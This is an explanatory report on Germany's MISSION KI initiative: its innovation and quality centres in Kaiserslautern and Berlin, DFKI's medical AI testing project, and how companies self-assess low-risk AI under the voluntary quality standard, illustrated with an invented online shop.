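# The MISSION KI innovation and quality centres in Kaiserslautern and Berlin

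## Why MISSION KI set up two centres, and what each was for

MISSION KI was a German federal initiative for trustworthy artificial intelligence. Its full name was the National Initiative for Artificial Intelligence and Data Economy, and it ran from May 2023 to December 2025. Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering, acatech, led it with money from the federal digital ministry. During that time the initiative opened two places with the same official name, Innovation and Quality Centre, or IQZ for short in German. One was in Kaiserslautern, a city in the state of Rhineland-Palatinate, at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). The other was in Berlin, in a hall of the Deutsches Technikmuseum, the German Museum of Technology. In spite of the shared name they did different jobs. The Kaiserslautern centre developed tests for AI, chiefly medical AI, and advised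 companies, while the Berlin centre was mainly a public exhibition. (The Deutsches Museum Bonn has an unrelated programme of the same name as the initiative.)

### Three pillars and one budget

The initiative's work had three pillars, according to acatech's *MISSION KI*, and the centres belonged to the second. The first pillar was data spaces, which are decentralised infrastructures through which companies and public bodies exchange data under common rules, while each decides who may use its data and for how long. MISSION KI and its partners wrote open-source software to make data easier to find and use across several such spaces. The second pillar, trustworthy AI, consisted of a voluntary quality standard and the two centres. The third, growth, consisted of a fellowship for founders of AI companies and events that matched AI start-ups with small and medium-sized firms that needed their products.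 The first of these events took place in Heilbronn in July 2024.

There is no evidence in the sources that the centres also worked on data spaces, although the initiative had "data economy" in its name. Simon Boffen, MISSION KI's deputy project manager, said in eco's interview *Trusted AI as a Location Advantage* (2025) that the partners tested their data tools inside existing data spaces, such as the Mobility Data Space. DFKI did use outside data for its work in Kaiserslautern, including historical records from the German Red Cross in Rhineland-Palatinate. But according to DFKI's *TrustifAI*, the records went into models that forecast demand for ambulances, and the research question was how to test such a service.

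The 2023 announcements put federal funding for MISSION KI at €32 million, while acatech's project page gives €32.5 million, a difference probably due to rounding. Both figures cover the whole initiative, including the data spaces and the start-up programme. Neither acatech nor DFKI appears to have published a budget for either centre. DFKI's project page lists a federal grant number but no amount, so outsiders can't work out how much went into testing methods and how much into an exhibition.

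### The line that the AI Act draws

The requirements European law places on AI, and their limits, help explain why a government would pay for AI testing. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, regulates AI according to risk. Article 5 bans some practices outright, Annex III lists high-risk uses, and Articles 9 to 15 contain the main requirements for high-risk systems, as *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) summarises. AI systems built into products can also count as high-risk, and much medical AI does.

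Below that threshold, the law requires little. *Design of a Quality Management System* (2024) gives the examples of a chatbot that answers customers' questions in a harmless setting, which carries limited transparency duties, and a spam filter, which carries none. The class depends on how the software is used, regardless of how sophisticated it is. A language model that chats with customers about their orders falls below the threshold, but would rise above it if a company used it to sift job applications.

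Above the threshold, the provider has to manage risks, govern its data and document all of it. The system must also reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and maintain that level for as long as it is in use. The word "appropriate" is vague, and *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the requirement into questions for the provider of a hiring system. Which events could trigger errors or inconsistencies? Does the cost of computing limit how robust the system can be? If the system uses another company's model, what ensures that the supplier discloses its performance figures? The regulation's text does not answer such questions, so the provider needs test methods, which were still being developed for many kinds of AI.

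MISSION KI worked on two gaps. It wrote a voluntary standard for systems below the threshold, where the law imposes few requirements, and DFKI set out to develop test procedures in Kaiserslautern for systems above it.

The high-risk obligations did not apply at any point during MISSION KI, and they still do not. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* describes. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines before the rules apply. A company that came to Kaiserslautern for help with high-risk AI was therefore preparing for rules that were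 still some years away.

### Advice, self-assessment and certification

A "quality centre" might do any of three things for a company, and they carry very different weight with a customer or a regulator.

A centre might give advice. An expert looks at a company's product and suggests tools or explains which risk class the product probably falls into. The company is free to ignore the advice, and can't use it to prove anything about the product to others.

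A centre might help with a self-assessment, in which the provider examines its own system by a set procedure and records the result, as under the MISSION KI standard. *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), a press release from VDE, the German electrical engineering association that helped to write the standard, describes a procedure that companies can carry out independently and that ends in a test report. VDE has since offered to guide companies through the procedure in consulting projects, under the title *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The customer again receives a report at the end, and theHTML procedure is still a self-assessment. Such a report can be honest, and a buyer can learn a good deal from it, but it rests on the provider's assessment of its own system.

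A centre might instead certify AI systems. Certification requires an independent body to check a system and formally attest that it meets stated requirements. Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert platform for AI, defines product certification as a neutral check that a product has the properties its maker promised. It describes process certification, in which the examiner looks at how a company develops and introduces its AI, as an alternative or a supplement.

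The difference between product and process matters in practice because a genuine certificate can attest to something other than what a buyer supposes. For example, certification bodies already offer certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management, but the standard covers how an organisation is managed. An auditor can establish that a company has a procedure for assessing impacts without learning how its model behaves when tested. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) warns that such a certificate does not automatically mean compliance with the AI Act. The same caution applies to test catalogues. Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, had a detailed AI assessment catalogue ready before the Act was final, so that catalogue cannot prove compliance on its own either.

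MISSION KI did not always distinguish between certification and self-assessment. In the eco interview of March 2025, Boffen promised AI providers "an efficient quality certification" through the standard. Eight months later, the partners presented a procedure that companies could run themselves.

### The plan of November 2023

On 24 November 2023, half a year after the initiative began, its leaders announced plans for AI centres in Berlin and Kaiserslautern at a presentation in Mainz, the capital of Rhineland-Palatinate. They also announced that six testing, standards and consulting organisations, including VDE, Fraunhofer IAIS and PwC Germany, would develop common quality standards as the basis for a voluntary German AI quality label. acatech's *MISSION KI* (2023) called the Berlin and Kaiserslautern sites "the first centres", which suggests that more were being considered. By the following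 summer, only two were being discussed.

The Kaiserslautern centre was planned as a point of contact for founders, start-ups and companies of any size that wanted to move AI out of the laboratory and into use. It would give them access to DFKI's research and to environments in which they could try out their systems. A showroom would make AI tangible for the public, and the partners would use a test environment to try their testing approaches on real applications, develop them further and establish the quality label. According to DFKI's *MISSION KI*, testing and standards bodies could also use the environments to develop their standards and keep adapting them as the technology changed.

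The plan for the Berlin centre was shorter and vaguer. The centre was for anyone who wanted to learn about AI and try it, and it would be a place to meet and discuss how society should use AI and within what limits.

Volker Wissing, then the federal digital minister, partly explained the choice of Berlin and Kaiserslautern in an interview with the German Press Agency, which Aussiedlerbote's *Wissing* reprints. Berlin would have a showroom where citizens could test AI. Kaiserslautern would be closer to business, and Wissing said the idea there had been to bring DFKI "a little more into play". DFKI already had its headquarters, researchers and industry contacts in Kaiserslautern, so a testing centre could build on them. Daniela Schmitt, the economics minister of Rhineland-Palatinate, welcomed the choice of Kaiserslautern as a boost for the state's start-ups.

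The interview also helps explain why so much of MISSION KI was voluntary. Wissing thought it was wrong to regulate the technology itself while it was changing so fast. He wanted to ban particular uses, such as scoring people's social behaviour, and otherwise have developers commit themselves to values like transparency. A voluntary quality label fits that outlook. By the time the Berlin centre opened, the AI Act was in force and Wissing was counting it as an advantage for Europe.

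### Two openings, two kinds of operator

The Kaiserslautern centre was the first to open. Wissing and Schmitt opened it at DFKI in July 2024, almost certainly on Friday the 19th. The only source for the exact day is *New AI center in Kaiserslautern* (Wolfenstein, 2024), a trade blog post of Monday 22 July that dates the ceremony to "last Friday". The September 2024 date that some readers may come across is that of a later article, Hannover Messe's *New institution pushes the pace for "AI Made in Germany"* (2024).

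The Berlin centre was due by the end of 2024 and opened a few weeks late, on 28 January 2025. BIFOLD's invitation, *Opening of the Innovation and Quality Center (IQZ) for Artificial Intelligence*, gave the date in advance, and the caption of a press photograph, Hina's *GERMANY AI MUSEUM* (2025), confirms it.

Both centres had little time. MISSION KI was funded for thirty-two months. The Kaiserslautern centre opened in the fifteenth month, a little over seventeen months before the project ended, and the Berlin centre opened with eleven months left.

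The two centres also had different operators. In Kaiserslautern, acatech and DFKI ran the centre jointly, with DFKI providing both the research and the location. In Berlin, MISSION KI, which in practice means acatech, ran the centre itself, and DFKI is not listed among the operators. The Deutsches Technikmuseum was a partner and host, as the title of its *A new guest in our museum* shows.

### Who did what

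Accounts from the time of the openings agree that the Kaiserslautern centre was for developing testing methods and the Berlin centre was for letting the public experience AI. The Kaiserslautern opening emphasised test procedures, starting with healthcare because the region has many medical, pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies and research institutes. DFKI was to build tools for judging the quality of medical AI from an early stage of its development, and to try them on cases such as skin cancer detection. The Berlin opening announcement, relayed in *IQZ Berlin* (Wolfenstein, 2025), describes the centre as a bridge between research, practical applications and the general public. The page *interactive experience space on artificial intelligence* on visitBerlin, the city's tourism site, gives the centre's full official title, including "Quality Center", but describes an exhibition.

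The two centres' roles overlapped somewhat. The 2023 plan included a showroom for Kaiserslautern, though DFKI's later descriptions of the centre focus on advice, workshops and test procedures and don't mention one. Zylla reports in *DARING TO BE TRANSPARENT*, a short piece for a Berlin city guide, that companies and start-ups could also get advice on trustworthy AI in connection with the Berlin centre. Visitors there could learn what quality assurance for AI involves, but there is no sign that anyone in Berlin developed test methods.

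Most likely, neither centre ever issued a certificate, and neither acatech nor DFKI nor the museum reports one. heise online's *Mission trust*, a report on the Berlin opening, states that the Kaiserslautern centre focused on monitoring and certifying trustworthy AI, but this seems to be the journalist's interpretation. DFKI's *Innovation & Quality Center Kaiserslautern* lists four consulting services: help with choosing open-source testing tools, building quality into the development process, and working out a system's risk class under the AI Act, as well as advice tailored to the individual company. DFKI's *The Innovation and Quality Centre (IQZ) Kaiserslautern* adds "quality checks" of specific applications, as part of the consulting. None of these services is certification in the sense of a formal attestation by an independent body.

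## Advice and medical AI testing at the Kaiserslautern centre

DFKI ran the Kaiserslautern centre's advice for companies and its work on medical AI tests as a single project called TrustifAI. The project's three tasks were to operate the centre, develop test procedures and try them out on five medical applications.

### Four kinds of advice

DFKI meant the centre for small companies and for people still thinking of founding one. For example, a start-up might have written software that sorts photographs of moles into harmless and suspicious ones, and an interested hospital might want evidence that it works. The centre focused on medicine, but Ludger van Elst and Adriano Lucieri, who both worked on the project, stressed in DFKI's autumn 2024 magazine issue *Vertrauenswürdige KI und Sprachtechnologie* that it was open to innovators from every sector.

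A medical AI start-up would benefit from first determining its software's risk class under the AI Act, which DFKI offered to help companies do. Software that judges whether a mole is suspicious would very probably count as high-risk, while a program that only sorts the photographs by date might well not. The advisers could explain the difference, but the start-up would remain responsible for classifying its software correctly.

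A company could also ask which tests to run. DFKI's staff would present open-source testing tools and help it choose the ones that suited its product. DFKI doesn't name the tools. Choosing between them is difficult because each measures only certain properties. For example, a program that checks whether the software's result changes when a photograph is slightly blurred will not reveal that the training data contained hardly any images of dark skin.

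A third service, "AI Quality by Design", dealt with the development process. Developers build in quality checks from an early stage, a principle Van Elst and Lucieri call "Trust by Design". For the mole software, this could mean deciding before training which patients the photographs have to represent, and setting some photographs aside for the final test. A start-up that discovers a gap in its data after training may have to collect new photographs and start again.

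The last service was advice tailored to the individual company, and DFKI gives few details of it. When the centre opened, Hannover Messe reported that support with testing would come later. By spring 2025 the consulting included quality checks, but DFKI has not explained what they involved or how many companies had one. It also gives no price for any of the four services. The workshops were free, so the advice may have been too.

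### The workshops

The first workshop was almost certainly a training session on the AI Act on 10 October 2024. According to the flyer, DFKI's *AI Act Basic Training* (2024), the appliedAI Institute for Europe was the partner, and the session was for AI developers from small organisations that had no compliance structures yet. Participants spent four hours working in small groups, in English, on the basics of the law, their organisation's role under it, the obligations for their own system, and the timetable. The role matters because the Act places different duties on companies that develop an AI system and those that only use one.

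The workshop on leadership and trustworthy AI followed on 29 November 2024, in German, for managers, entrepreneurs and people who make decisions about AI in industry. The programme in Urban (2024), *Workshop „Leadership und vertrauenswürdige KI in der Praxis“*, began with an hour on current AI technologies, followed by seventy-five minutes on how AI changes leadership and an hour on trustworthy AI. The speakers were Sylke Piéch from DFKI's Berlin site and van Elst, Lucieri and their colleague David Dembinsky from Kaiserslautern. Urban's listing marks the event as not free, but DFKI's flyer, *Leadership & vertrauenswürdige KI in der Praxis* (2024), lists it as free. The flyer is probably right, since the next two workshops were also free.

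DFKI's *3rd Workshop of the IQZ Kaiserslautern* (2025), held in English on the afternoon of 30 January 2025, was about transparency. It was aimed at AI users, entrepreneurs and executives, and covered how AI comes to make biased decisions, how to document a system well, and how to choose or introduce trustworthy AI in a company. Dembinsky gave an introduction to trustworthy AI, Jana Fehr of the Berlin Institute of Health at Charité spoke about transparency, and Hiba Najjar of DFKI spoke about forms of transparency beyond documentation. DFKI announced the workshop as the first in a series on transparency, but there is no record of a second.

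Four weeks later, on 26 February 2025, Piéch, Lucieri and Dembinsky repeated the leadership workshop at the newly opened Berlin centre, as DFKI's *Workshop “Leadership and trustworthy AI in practice”* (2025) shows. No announcement of a later workshop can be found, although MISSION KI ran for another ten months and DFKI still described the workshops as regular that spring. DFKI has not published attendance figures for any of the four workshops. Judging by the agendas, participants learned a good deal about the law and what makes AI trustworthy, but no session was specifically about running a technical test.

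### People and premises

Andreas Dengel, DFKI's executive director in Kaiserslautern, represented the centre in public. He also heads the research department for Smart Data and Knowledge Services, where van Elst works. DFKI lists van Elst and Professor Sebastian Vollmer as contacts for TrustifAI. Lucieri, Dembinsky and Najjar (spelled "Najar" in the workshop announcements) did research and spoke at workshops. Fehr and Piéch were guest speakers, though Piéch also works for DFKI. There is no published staff list, so the team may have been larger.

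The centre shared DFKI's address at Trippstadter Straße 122, where the Kaiserslautern workshops took place. DFKI probably never built the showroom from the 2023 plan, but it made more progress on the test environment. Van Elst and Lucieri wrote in autumn 2024 that DFKI would try out its methods in purpose-built test environments, and by the following spring DFKI was working on a "test platform". The platform seems to have been software rather than a room that companies could visit, and DFKI has not announced that it was ready.

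### What TrustifAI set out to build

Van Elst and Lucieri start from two problems. Companies developing AI need to know how to make their systems trustworthy while there is still time to change them. Buyers need an easy way to see which systems on the market are trustworthy enough for their purpose. At present, buyers can hardly check the quality of a system's results, so they either hesitate to use it or take a risk of unknown size.

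DFKI's *Trustworthy AI* describes two planned platforms. A "quality platform" would recommend techniques that developers could use to make a particular system more trustworthy. The test platform would then use technical tools to measure how trustworthy the system was. For the mole software, the quality platform might suggest a way to compensate for unbalanced training data, and the test platform might measure whether the software still missed more cancers on dark skin than on light skin. DFKI wanted to cover transparency, fairness, data protection, robustness and cybersecurity, among other qualities.

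DFKI and its partners were also developing five medical applications on which to try these methods. In spring 2025, when MISSION KI had about nine months left, DFKI described those trials as still to come. It does not appear to have released either platform or published test results for any of the applications. Research by other groups gives a fair idea of the problems the tests would have needed to detect.

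### The five medical cases

The first application detects skin cancer in dermatoscopic images, which doctors take through an illuminated magnifier. Its worst error would be to classify a cancer as harmless, because the disease would then progress untreated. *Evaluating Machine Learning-based Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2024) compared two such models. Both had similar error rates for men and women, but they performed less equally across skin tones. Adjusting the models' outputs narrowed the gap in missed cancers but not in false alarms. According to *CAMEO* (2026), most skin cancer datasets show lighter skin, so models miss early disease in patients with darker skin.

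An overall score can hide this failure. If a test includes 95 cancers on light skin and five on dark skin, software that misses five of the 95 and three of the five still finds 92 per cent overall, even though it misses most of those on dark skin. A useful test would have to report the results for light and dark skin separately, and would need far more than five cancers on dark skin for that result to be reliable.

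The second application uses video of patients taken before an operation to predict problems with intubation, the insertion of a breathing tube into the windpipe. A false alarm means some extra preparation for the team. If the software wrongly predicts an easy intubation, the team may lack the right equipment or an experienced colleague when the patient can no longer breathe unaided. So a test would have to count the two errors separately and give much more weight to missed warnings. It should also include videos from several hospitals, because software that works with one clinic's camera and lighting may fail with another's.

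In the third case, tumour treatment, the AI helps doctors decide on a therapy. The danger is a recommendation that is plausible in general but wrong for the patient. *OpenTumorBoard* (2026) measures how well language models handle cases from real tumour boards, the meetings in which specialists from several fields agree on a treatment. The best score was 3.43 out of 5 for agreement with the specialist's answer to a single question from a meeting, but 2.78 for agreement with the board's conclusion when the models had to simulate the whole discussion. DFKI has not disclosed whether its own system uses a language model. If it does, a test of single questions would probably overstate its performance.

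The fourth case is forecasting demand for ambulances, which matters medically because an ambulance in the wrong district arrives late. *Predicting Ambulance Demand* (Zhou, 2016) explains that the task is difficult because ambulance services want a forecast for each hour and each square kilometre, and at that scale the number of calls is almost always zero. A program that always predicted zero would be right nearly all the time but useless. The test has to check whether the forecast would have put enough crews nearby when and where calls did come in.

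DFKI's descriptions of the fifth case differ. In 2024, van Elst and Lucieri described its purpose as improving treatment plans for psychiatric patients, whereas DFKI's project page gives it as training therapists in psychotherapeutic outpatient clinics. DFKI may have changed the project or described one system in two ways. If the system trains therapists by simulating conversations, the main risk is the one *MyMentorLLM* (2026) describes, that a convincing dialogue can still contain an implausible patient or an unreliable supervisor. Trainees would struggle to notice because they are still learning what real patients are like. Experienced therapists would have to judge the whole exercise, including the feedback, and not just whether the conversation sounds natural.

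### How to test an explanation

DFKI's team published research with MISSION KI money. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods for testing the explanations that accompany an AI system's decisions. It acknowledges MISSION KI under the same grant number as TrustifAI, and its co-authors include Najjar and Dengel.

Such an explanation might be a heatmap, which colours the parts of a photograph that counted most towards the software's verdict. Suppose the heatmap for a mole highlights a ruler at the edge of the picture. Either the software has learned to rely on rulers, or the heatmap is wrong and the software is fine. A doctor can't tell which by looking. A heatmap that highlights the mole doesn't prove the software is sound either, because it may fail to show what faulty software relied on. This is dangerous because people tend to trust a prediction more when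 it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation closely.

Dembinsky and colleagues therefore looked for measures that a computer can calculate without people's opinions. They searched three databases for existing surveys, added papers they knew from elsewhere, and followed references back to the work that first proposed each measure. They reviewed 1,459 papers, screened 866 in full and kept 362. These contained more than 400 measures, which the team sorted into 41 groups.

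Eighteen of the groups directly measure fidelity, meaning whether the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning. One popular method alters the parts of the image that the heatmap marks as important and checks whether the verdict changes. This can mislead when the rest of the image contains the same information, because the verdict may not change even though the heatmap was right. The most common method, with 119 references, compares the explanation with a known correct answer, often marked by hand. But this may only show that the explanation matches human expectations. If software relies on rulers, an accurate heatmap would get a bad score even though it had revealed the fault.

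The review also contains advice that a start-up could use. Developers should first establish which type of explanation they have, since this rules out many of the measures. When in doubt, they should put fidelity first. They should also combine several measures and compare the results with those of a random explanation. DFKI has put an interactive version of the catalogue online.

The team acknowledges that it did not run the catalogue's measures on any models. This is a large gap, because the team can't say which measures work best in practice or when they contradict each other. Few of the measures come with a threshold for a good explanation, so a start-up can learn from the review how to test its heatmaps, but not what score would be good enough for a hospital.

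### After 2025

It is unclear whether the centre was still operating in 2026. MISSION KI, which ran it jointly with DFKI, ended in December 2025, and DFKI seems to have announced neither a closure nor a successor. The page advertising the four services was still online in July 2026, but this is weak evidence because the page is undated and does not seem closely maintained. Its English text still contains undecided translations such as "founders/entrepreneurs". The joint operation most likely ended with the project, though DFKI's researchers may still advise companies that approach them.

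DFKI's other work on trustworthy AI includes CERTAIN, a European research initiative. In 2025, Philipp Slusallek, DFKI's executive director in Saarbrücken, said the Kaiserslautern centre supported companies with practical testing and advice, while CERTAIN concentrated on connecting researchers, basic research into methods and ethical guidelines. For a start-up with an untested product, CERTAIN would not be an obvious replacement for the centre.

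## How a company tests a low-risk AI system with the MISSION KI standard

Companies whose software falls below the AI Act's high-risk threshold can test it with the MISSION KI Quality Standard for Low-Risk AI. The partners presented this voluntary standard and a digital testing portal at a conference in Berlin on 26 November 2025. Companies assess their own systems, and the resulting report is meant for customers, investors and public buyers.

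### Who wrote it

VDE says it wrote the standard with four other organisations: the consulting firm PwC Germany, the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, the AI Quality & Testing Hub, and TÜV AI.Lab, which works on AI for Germany's TÜV inspection organisations. VDE (2023) reported at the start of the work that the digital ministry and acatech had commissioned it. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Neu gegründete Initiative MISSION KI entwickelt Gütesiegel für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) also names CertifAI as a partner, but VDE's list two years later does not. None of the partners seems to have explained why CertifAI left.

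The two centres probably had no part in writing the standard. DFKI is not among its authors. Simon Boffen's slides for a November 2024 workshop, which DKE, Germany's electrical standards body, published in *SMART Standards für skalierbare KI-Prüfung* (2024), show the standard and the centres as separate items. The partners may have tried out their testing approaches in Kaiserslautern, as originally planned, but neither they nor DFKI report it.

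The fullest public account of the procedure is acatech's entry in the OECD's online catalogue of AI tools. The upper half of the entry summarises the final standard, but the lower half is older text that still uses the name "minimum standard" and gives a different explanation of how a system passes.

The MISSION KI standard's principles are based on the ethics guidelines of the European Commission's expert group on AI, which also influenced the AI Act. Its test criteria come mainly from a VDE specification, Fraunhofer IAIS's test catalogue, and the criteria for AI in the cloud from Germany's federal cybersecurity office.

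### How a value becomes something to check

Transparency is hard to test because people can honestly disagree about whether a system has it. The standard addresses this with the VCIO model (values, criteria, indicators and observables), which the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2020) had earlier applied to AI ethics. Each level is more concrete than the one above it, and only the observables are rated directly.

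Take the value of data quality, protection and governance. One of its criteria is the protection of personal data. An indicator for that criterion might be how far a company limits the personal data its model learns from, and an observable might be whether it deletes former customers' records before training. Two people who look at the same records should be able to agree on that. (The indicator and the observable are made up for this explanation.)

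The standard has six such values, which it calls quality dimensions. The other five are non-discrimination, transparency, human oversight and control, reliability, and AI-specific cybersecurity. The older half of acatech's entry divides the six into fifteen criteria. Data has four, including data access and the protection of a company's own secrets, while cybersecurity has one, resistance to attacks on the AI itself. Bertelsmann Stiftung's list of values also contained environmental sustainability, which is not one of the six, so a company can probably pass without measuring its system's electricity use.

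### The procedure, with a shop as illustration

The online shop in this example is invented, as are its observables, ratings and test results. It sells cosmetics, cleaning products and health products, and its AI system recommends products to customers based on their past purchases.

The shop first describes the use case: the system's purpose, its main parts, the other systems it connects to and where it operates. VDE adds data management and the system's limits to this list. The shop writes that the recommender chooses six products for the home page and the weekly email and does not set prices. The result will apply only to the purpose stated in this description.

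The shop then carries out the protection needs analysis. It considers what damage could follow if the system did not work as intended, and typically rates each need as high, moderate or low. The analysis also saves work. Under the older text, a company must always examine reliability but can leave out all or part of the other dimensions if it meets set conditions. acatech gives the example of an AI that distributes electricity. Its decisions depend on technical measurements, so discrimination is a minor concern, but operators and regulators have to be able to find out why it sent power where it did.

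A useless recommendation loses the shop at most one sale, so the need for good performance is low. The need to avoid unjustified distortions is moderate, because the recommender might steer women towards more expensive versions of the same product. The shop rates the need to protect personal data as high, because purchases can reveal a pregnancy or an illness and family members often share an account.

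The shop then rates each observable from A, the strongest fulfilment, to D, which means the shop has not met the requirement. Each rating comes with concrete expectations, such as which analyses the shop has done, which measures it has taken and, where relevant, whether it has explicitly accepted the remaining risk.

| Criterion | Protection need | Observable | First rating | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
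| Performance and robustness | Low | Customers buy more from the recommendations than from a plain list of bestsellers | A | A |
| Avoidance of unjustified distortions | Moderate | Women and men see equally expensive versions of the same product | A | A |
| Protection of personal data | High | Recommendations do not reveal a pregnancy | D | A |
| Protection of personal data | High | The shop deletes former customers' purchases from the training data | B | A |

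The shop has to back up its ratings with documents and, where possible, technical tests, so that others can verify them. A deletion log is enough for the last row of the table. It shows that the shop deletes the purchases, but only once a year, which is why the rating is a B.

For the pregnancy row, the shop has to test the recommender itself, using 500 purchase histories that include a pregnancy test and 500 that do not, all from customers who have never bought anything for a baby. The recommender suggests baby products to 140 of the customers who bought a pregnancy test and to 10 of the others. The shop gives itself a D because anyone who shares a screen with one of those 140 could correctly guess why those products appeared.

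To see whether it passes, the shop combines the ratings for each criterion into one and compares the result with the minimum for the protection need. A high need requires an A. acatech does not give the minimum for moderate and low needs, or the formula for combining ratings, but neither affects the result here. The criteria for performance and distortions have only As, so they pass. The shop fails on personal data because no sensible formula would combine a D and a B into an A.

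It would fail even if the rest of its data management were perfect. Under the older text, a system had to reach its target for each of the six values, which might have let a company offset poor data protection with excellent data quality. The final rule applies to each criterion separately and is probably stricter.

The shop removes pregnancy tests from the training data and trains the model again. The figure falls from 140 to 60, still six times that for the other customers. A shop that had relied on a written policy of ignoring pregnancy tests would have stopped there and believed that the problem was solved. But folic acid tablets, which many women take early in pregnancy, also indicate pregnancy. Once the shop has removed those as well, the figure is 11, against 10 for the others. The shop also automates the deletion of former customers' purchases, so that it takes a day. Both observables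 now merit an A and the criterion passes.

The shop can choose to have an outside body validate its findings. It then fills in the standard's report template to show how far the system meets the requirements and where it could improve.

The report covers only the version that the shop tested. It becomes invalid if the system's purpose changes (for instance, if the shop starts using it to set individual prices), if outside conditions shift materially, or if the shop significantly modifies the system. Removing the folic acid tablets changed the model, so the shop had to repeat its other tests before it could rely on those A ratings. Many shops retrain their recommenders every week, but acatech's summary does not define when retraining counts as a significant modification, so a company would have to decide that for itself.

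### The testing portal

The portal guides a company through these steps, stores its documents and gives it access to a collection of technical testing tools. According to acatech, the code is open source and available on GitHub. Neither acatech nor VDE names the tools, so it is hard to judge how much of the technical work the portal does for a company. The difficult part for the shop was thinking of the pregnancy test.

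A year before the launch, MISSION KI's staff were considering more automated testing, an idea Philipp Heß presented at the workshop that DKE documented. Standards bodies would write requirements in a form that computers can read. Software would measure a property of the AI system, compare the result with the required value and pass the result on for a company's own declaration or for a certificate. Developers could run the check every time they changed their system, which would largely solve the problem of reports that cover only one version.

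Heß acknowledged that the requirements have to be unambiguous and measurable, and that someone still has to combine the automatic results with checks that no program can do. Heß's colleague Achim Meyer addressed companies' reluctance to hand their models to a tester. Meyer proposed bringing the model and the test data together on a neutral provider's computers. The slides list the MISSION KI standard as a candidate for a trial, with the application still to be announced. There is no sign that the finished portal works this way.

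### What a pass is worth

acatech describes the outcome as a "plausibility check". If a system passes, the measures that the company has documented appear appropriate for the needs it has identified. The standard does not quantify the risk that remains. The shop knows that its recommender met the requirements, but it has no estimate of how many customers the system will still embarrass.

The weakest point is probably the protection needs analysis, because the company itself decides which ratings it has to reach. If the shop had rated its need to protect personal data as low, it would no longer have needed an A, and nobody outside the company would have had to agree. A buyer who receives a report should therefore read that analysis before the ratings, and ask whether anyone independent has validated the ratings.

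Self-rating also makes products harder to compare. One of the uses VDE has in mind is for public buyers to compare AI systems by uniform criteria. But if a strict supplier gives itself a B where a careless competitor gives itself an A, the competitor's system looks better.

The main argument for such a light procedure is its low cost. Nora Dörr, who managed the project at VDE, points out that start-ups and smaller firms have limited staff and money for bringing an AI system to market. The law does not require them to test a product recommender, so many would skip testing if it were expensive. In *Datenschutzkonformer und digital-souveräner Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz mit beschränktem oder minimalem Risiko* (2026), the data protection authority for the German state of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern (LfDI MV) observes that most guides deal with high-risk systems and are therefore complex. It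 wrote a simpler one for small firms and public offices that use low-risk AI.

Neither acatech nor VDE says how many hours an assessment takes, so the cost of the MISSION KI procedure is unclear. Still, the shop would have found its leak without paying an auditor. The procedure can be very useful to a company that wants to find faults in its own product, probably more useful than the report is to a buyer.

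### What became of the quality label

The partners had planned to base the voluntary quality label of 2023 on their standard. Fraunhofer IAIS explained that the label was meant to give private and business users more certainty about systems for which the law required only transparency, and to set minimum requirements in the market. A label would have had a big advantage over a report for private users in particular, because people might look for a label on a website, but hardly anyone reads a test report before buying an everyday product.

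A year later, Boffen's slides presented a "voluntary minimum standard" and did not mention a label. In its press release of November 2025, VDE promises companies "structured proof of quality", by which it means the test report. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments* still has a heading for the voluntary AI quality label from the old plan, but the text below it is about a minimum standard.

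The partners delivered the common criteria and the procedure, but apparently no label, and they don't seem to have said why. The reason is probably that a label needs a permanent owner to award it, follow up complaints and withdraw it from products that no longer qualify. MISSION KI ended about a month after it presented the standard.

### Who uses the standard

In the consulting projects that VDE has advertised since February 2026, its experts hold a kick-off workshop with the company, analyse the use case, and prepare the protection needs analysis and the quality assessment. The experts and the company then take turns working on the assessment and write up the results together. An experienced consultant may well make the ratings stricter, but the result is still a self-assessment. The first half-hour of advice is free. VDE does not publish the price of further advice or the number of its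 clients.

Beyond that, there is little evidence of uptake. VDE also recommends the standard in a general article on AI quality, but it co-wrote the standard, so the recommendation isn't independent. The OECD's catalogue listed no use cases in January 2026. This doesn't prove much, because the standard had launched only two months earlier and the catalogue relies on users to send in their experiences. No company seems to have announced publicly that its system passed.

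Germany's inspection organisations have also developed their own offers for this market. TÜV SÜD, one of the largest, has a test mark for low-risk AI. Its first uses include driverless vehicles that move goods inside buildings and software that reduces the energy wasted by automatic sliding doors. Each kind of application has its own test programme, covering areas such as robustness, energy efficiency and functional safety. TÜV SÜD's announcement does not mention MISSION KI, and its approach is quite different from using a single catalogue for every kind of AI.

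TÜV AI.Lab, which helped write the MISSION KI standard, also developed the TÜV organisations' joint certificate, so the certificate might seem more likely to draw on the standard. In September 2026, TÜV-Verband announced in *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI* that companies could get the certificate from the end of the year. By late November, the start of regular operation had moved to 2027, according to its *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. The pilot partners were a software company, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege.

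*TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* (Hesse, 2026) describes three separate certificates. The "AI Core Check" covers basic quality and safety in systems outside the high-risk class, which the MISSION KI standard also covers. "AI Risk Coverage" uses on-site inspections to examine how a provider limits the risks of a particular use, and "AI Assurance" adds tests of selected properties, such as how the system copes with unexpected inputs. The article does not mention MISSION KI either. TÜV AI.Lab may have reused ideas from the earlier work, but there is no evidence that the certificate builds on the standard.

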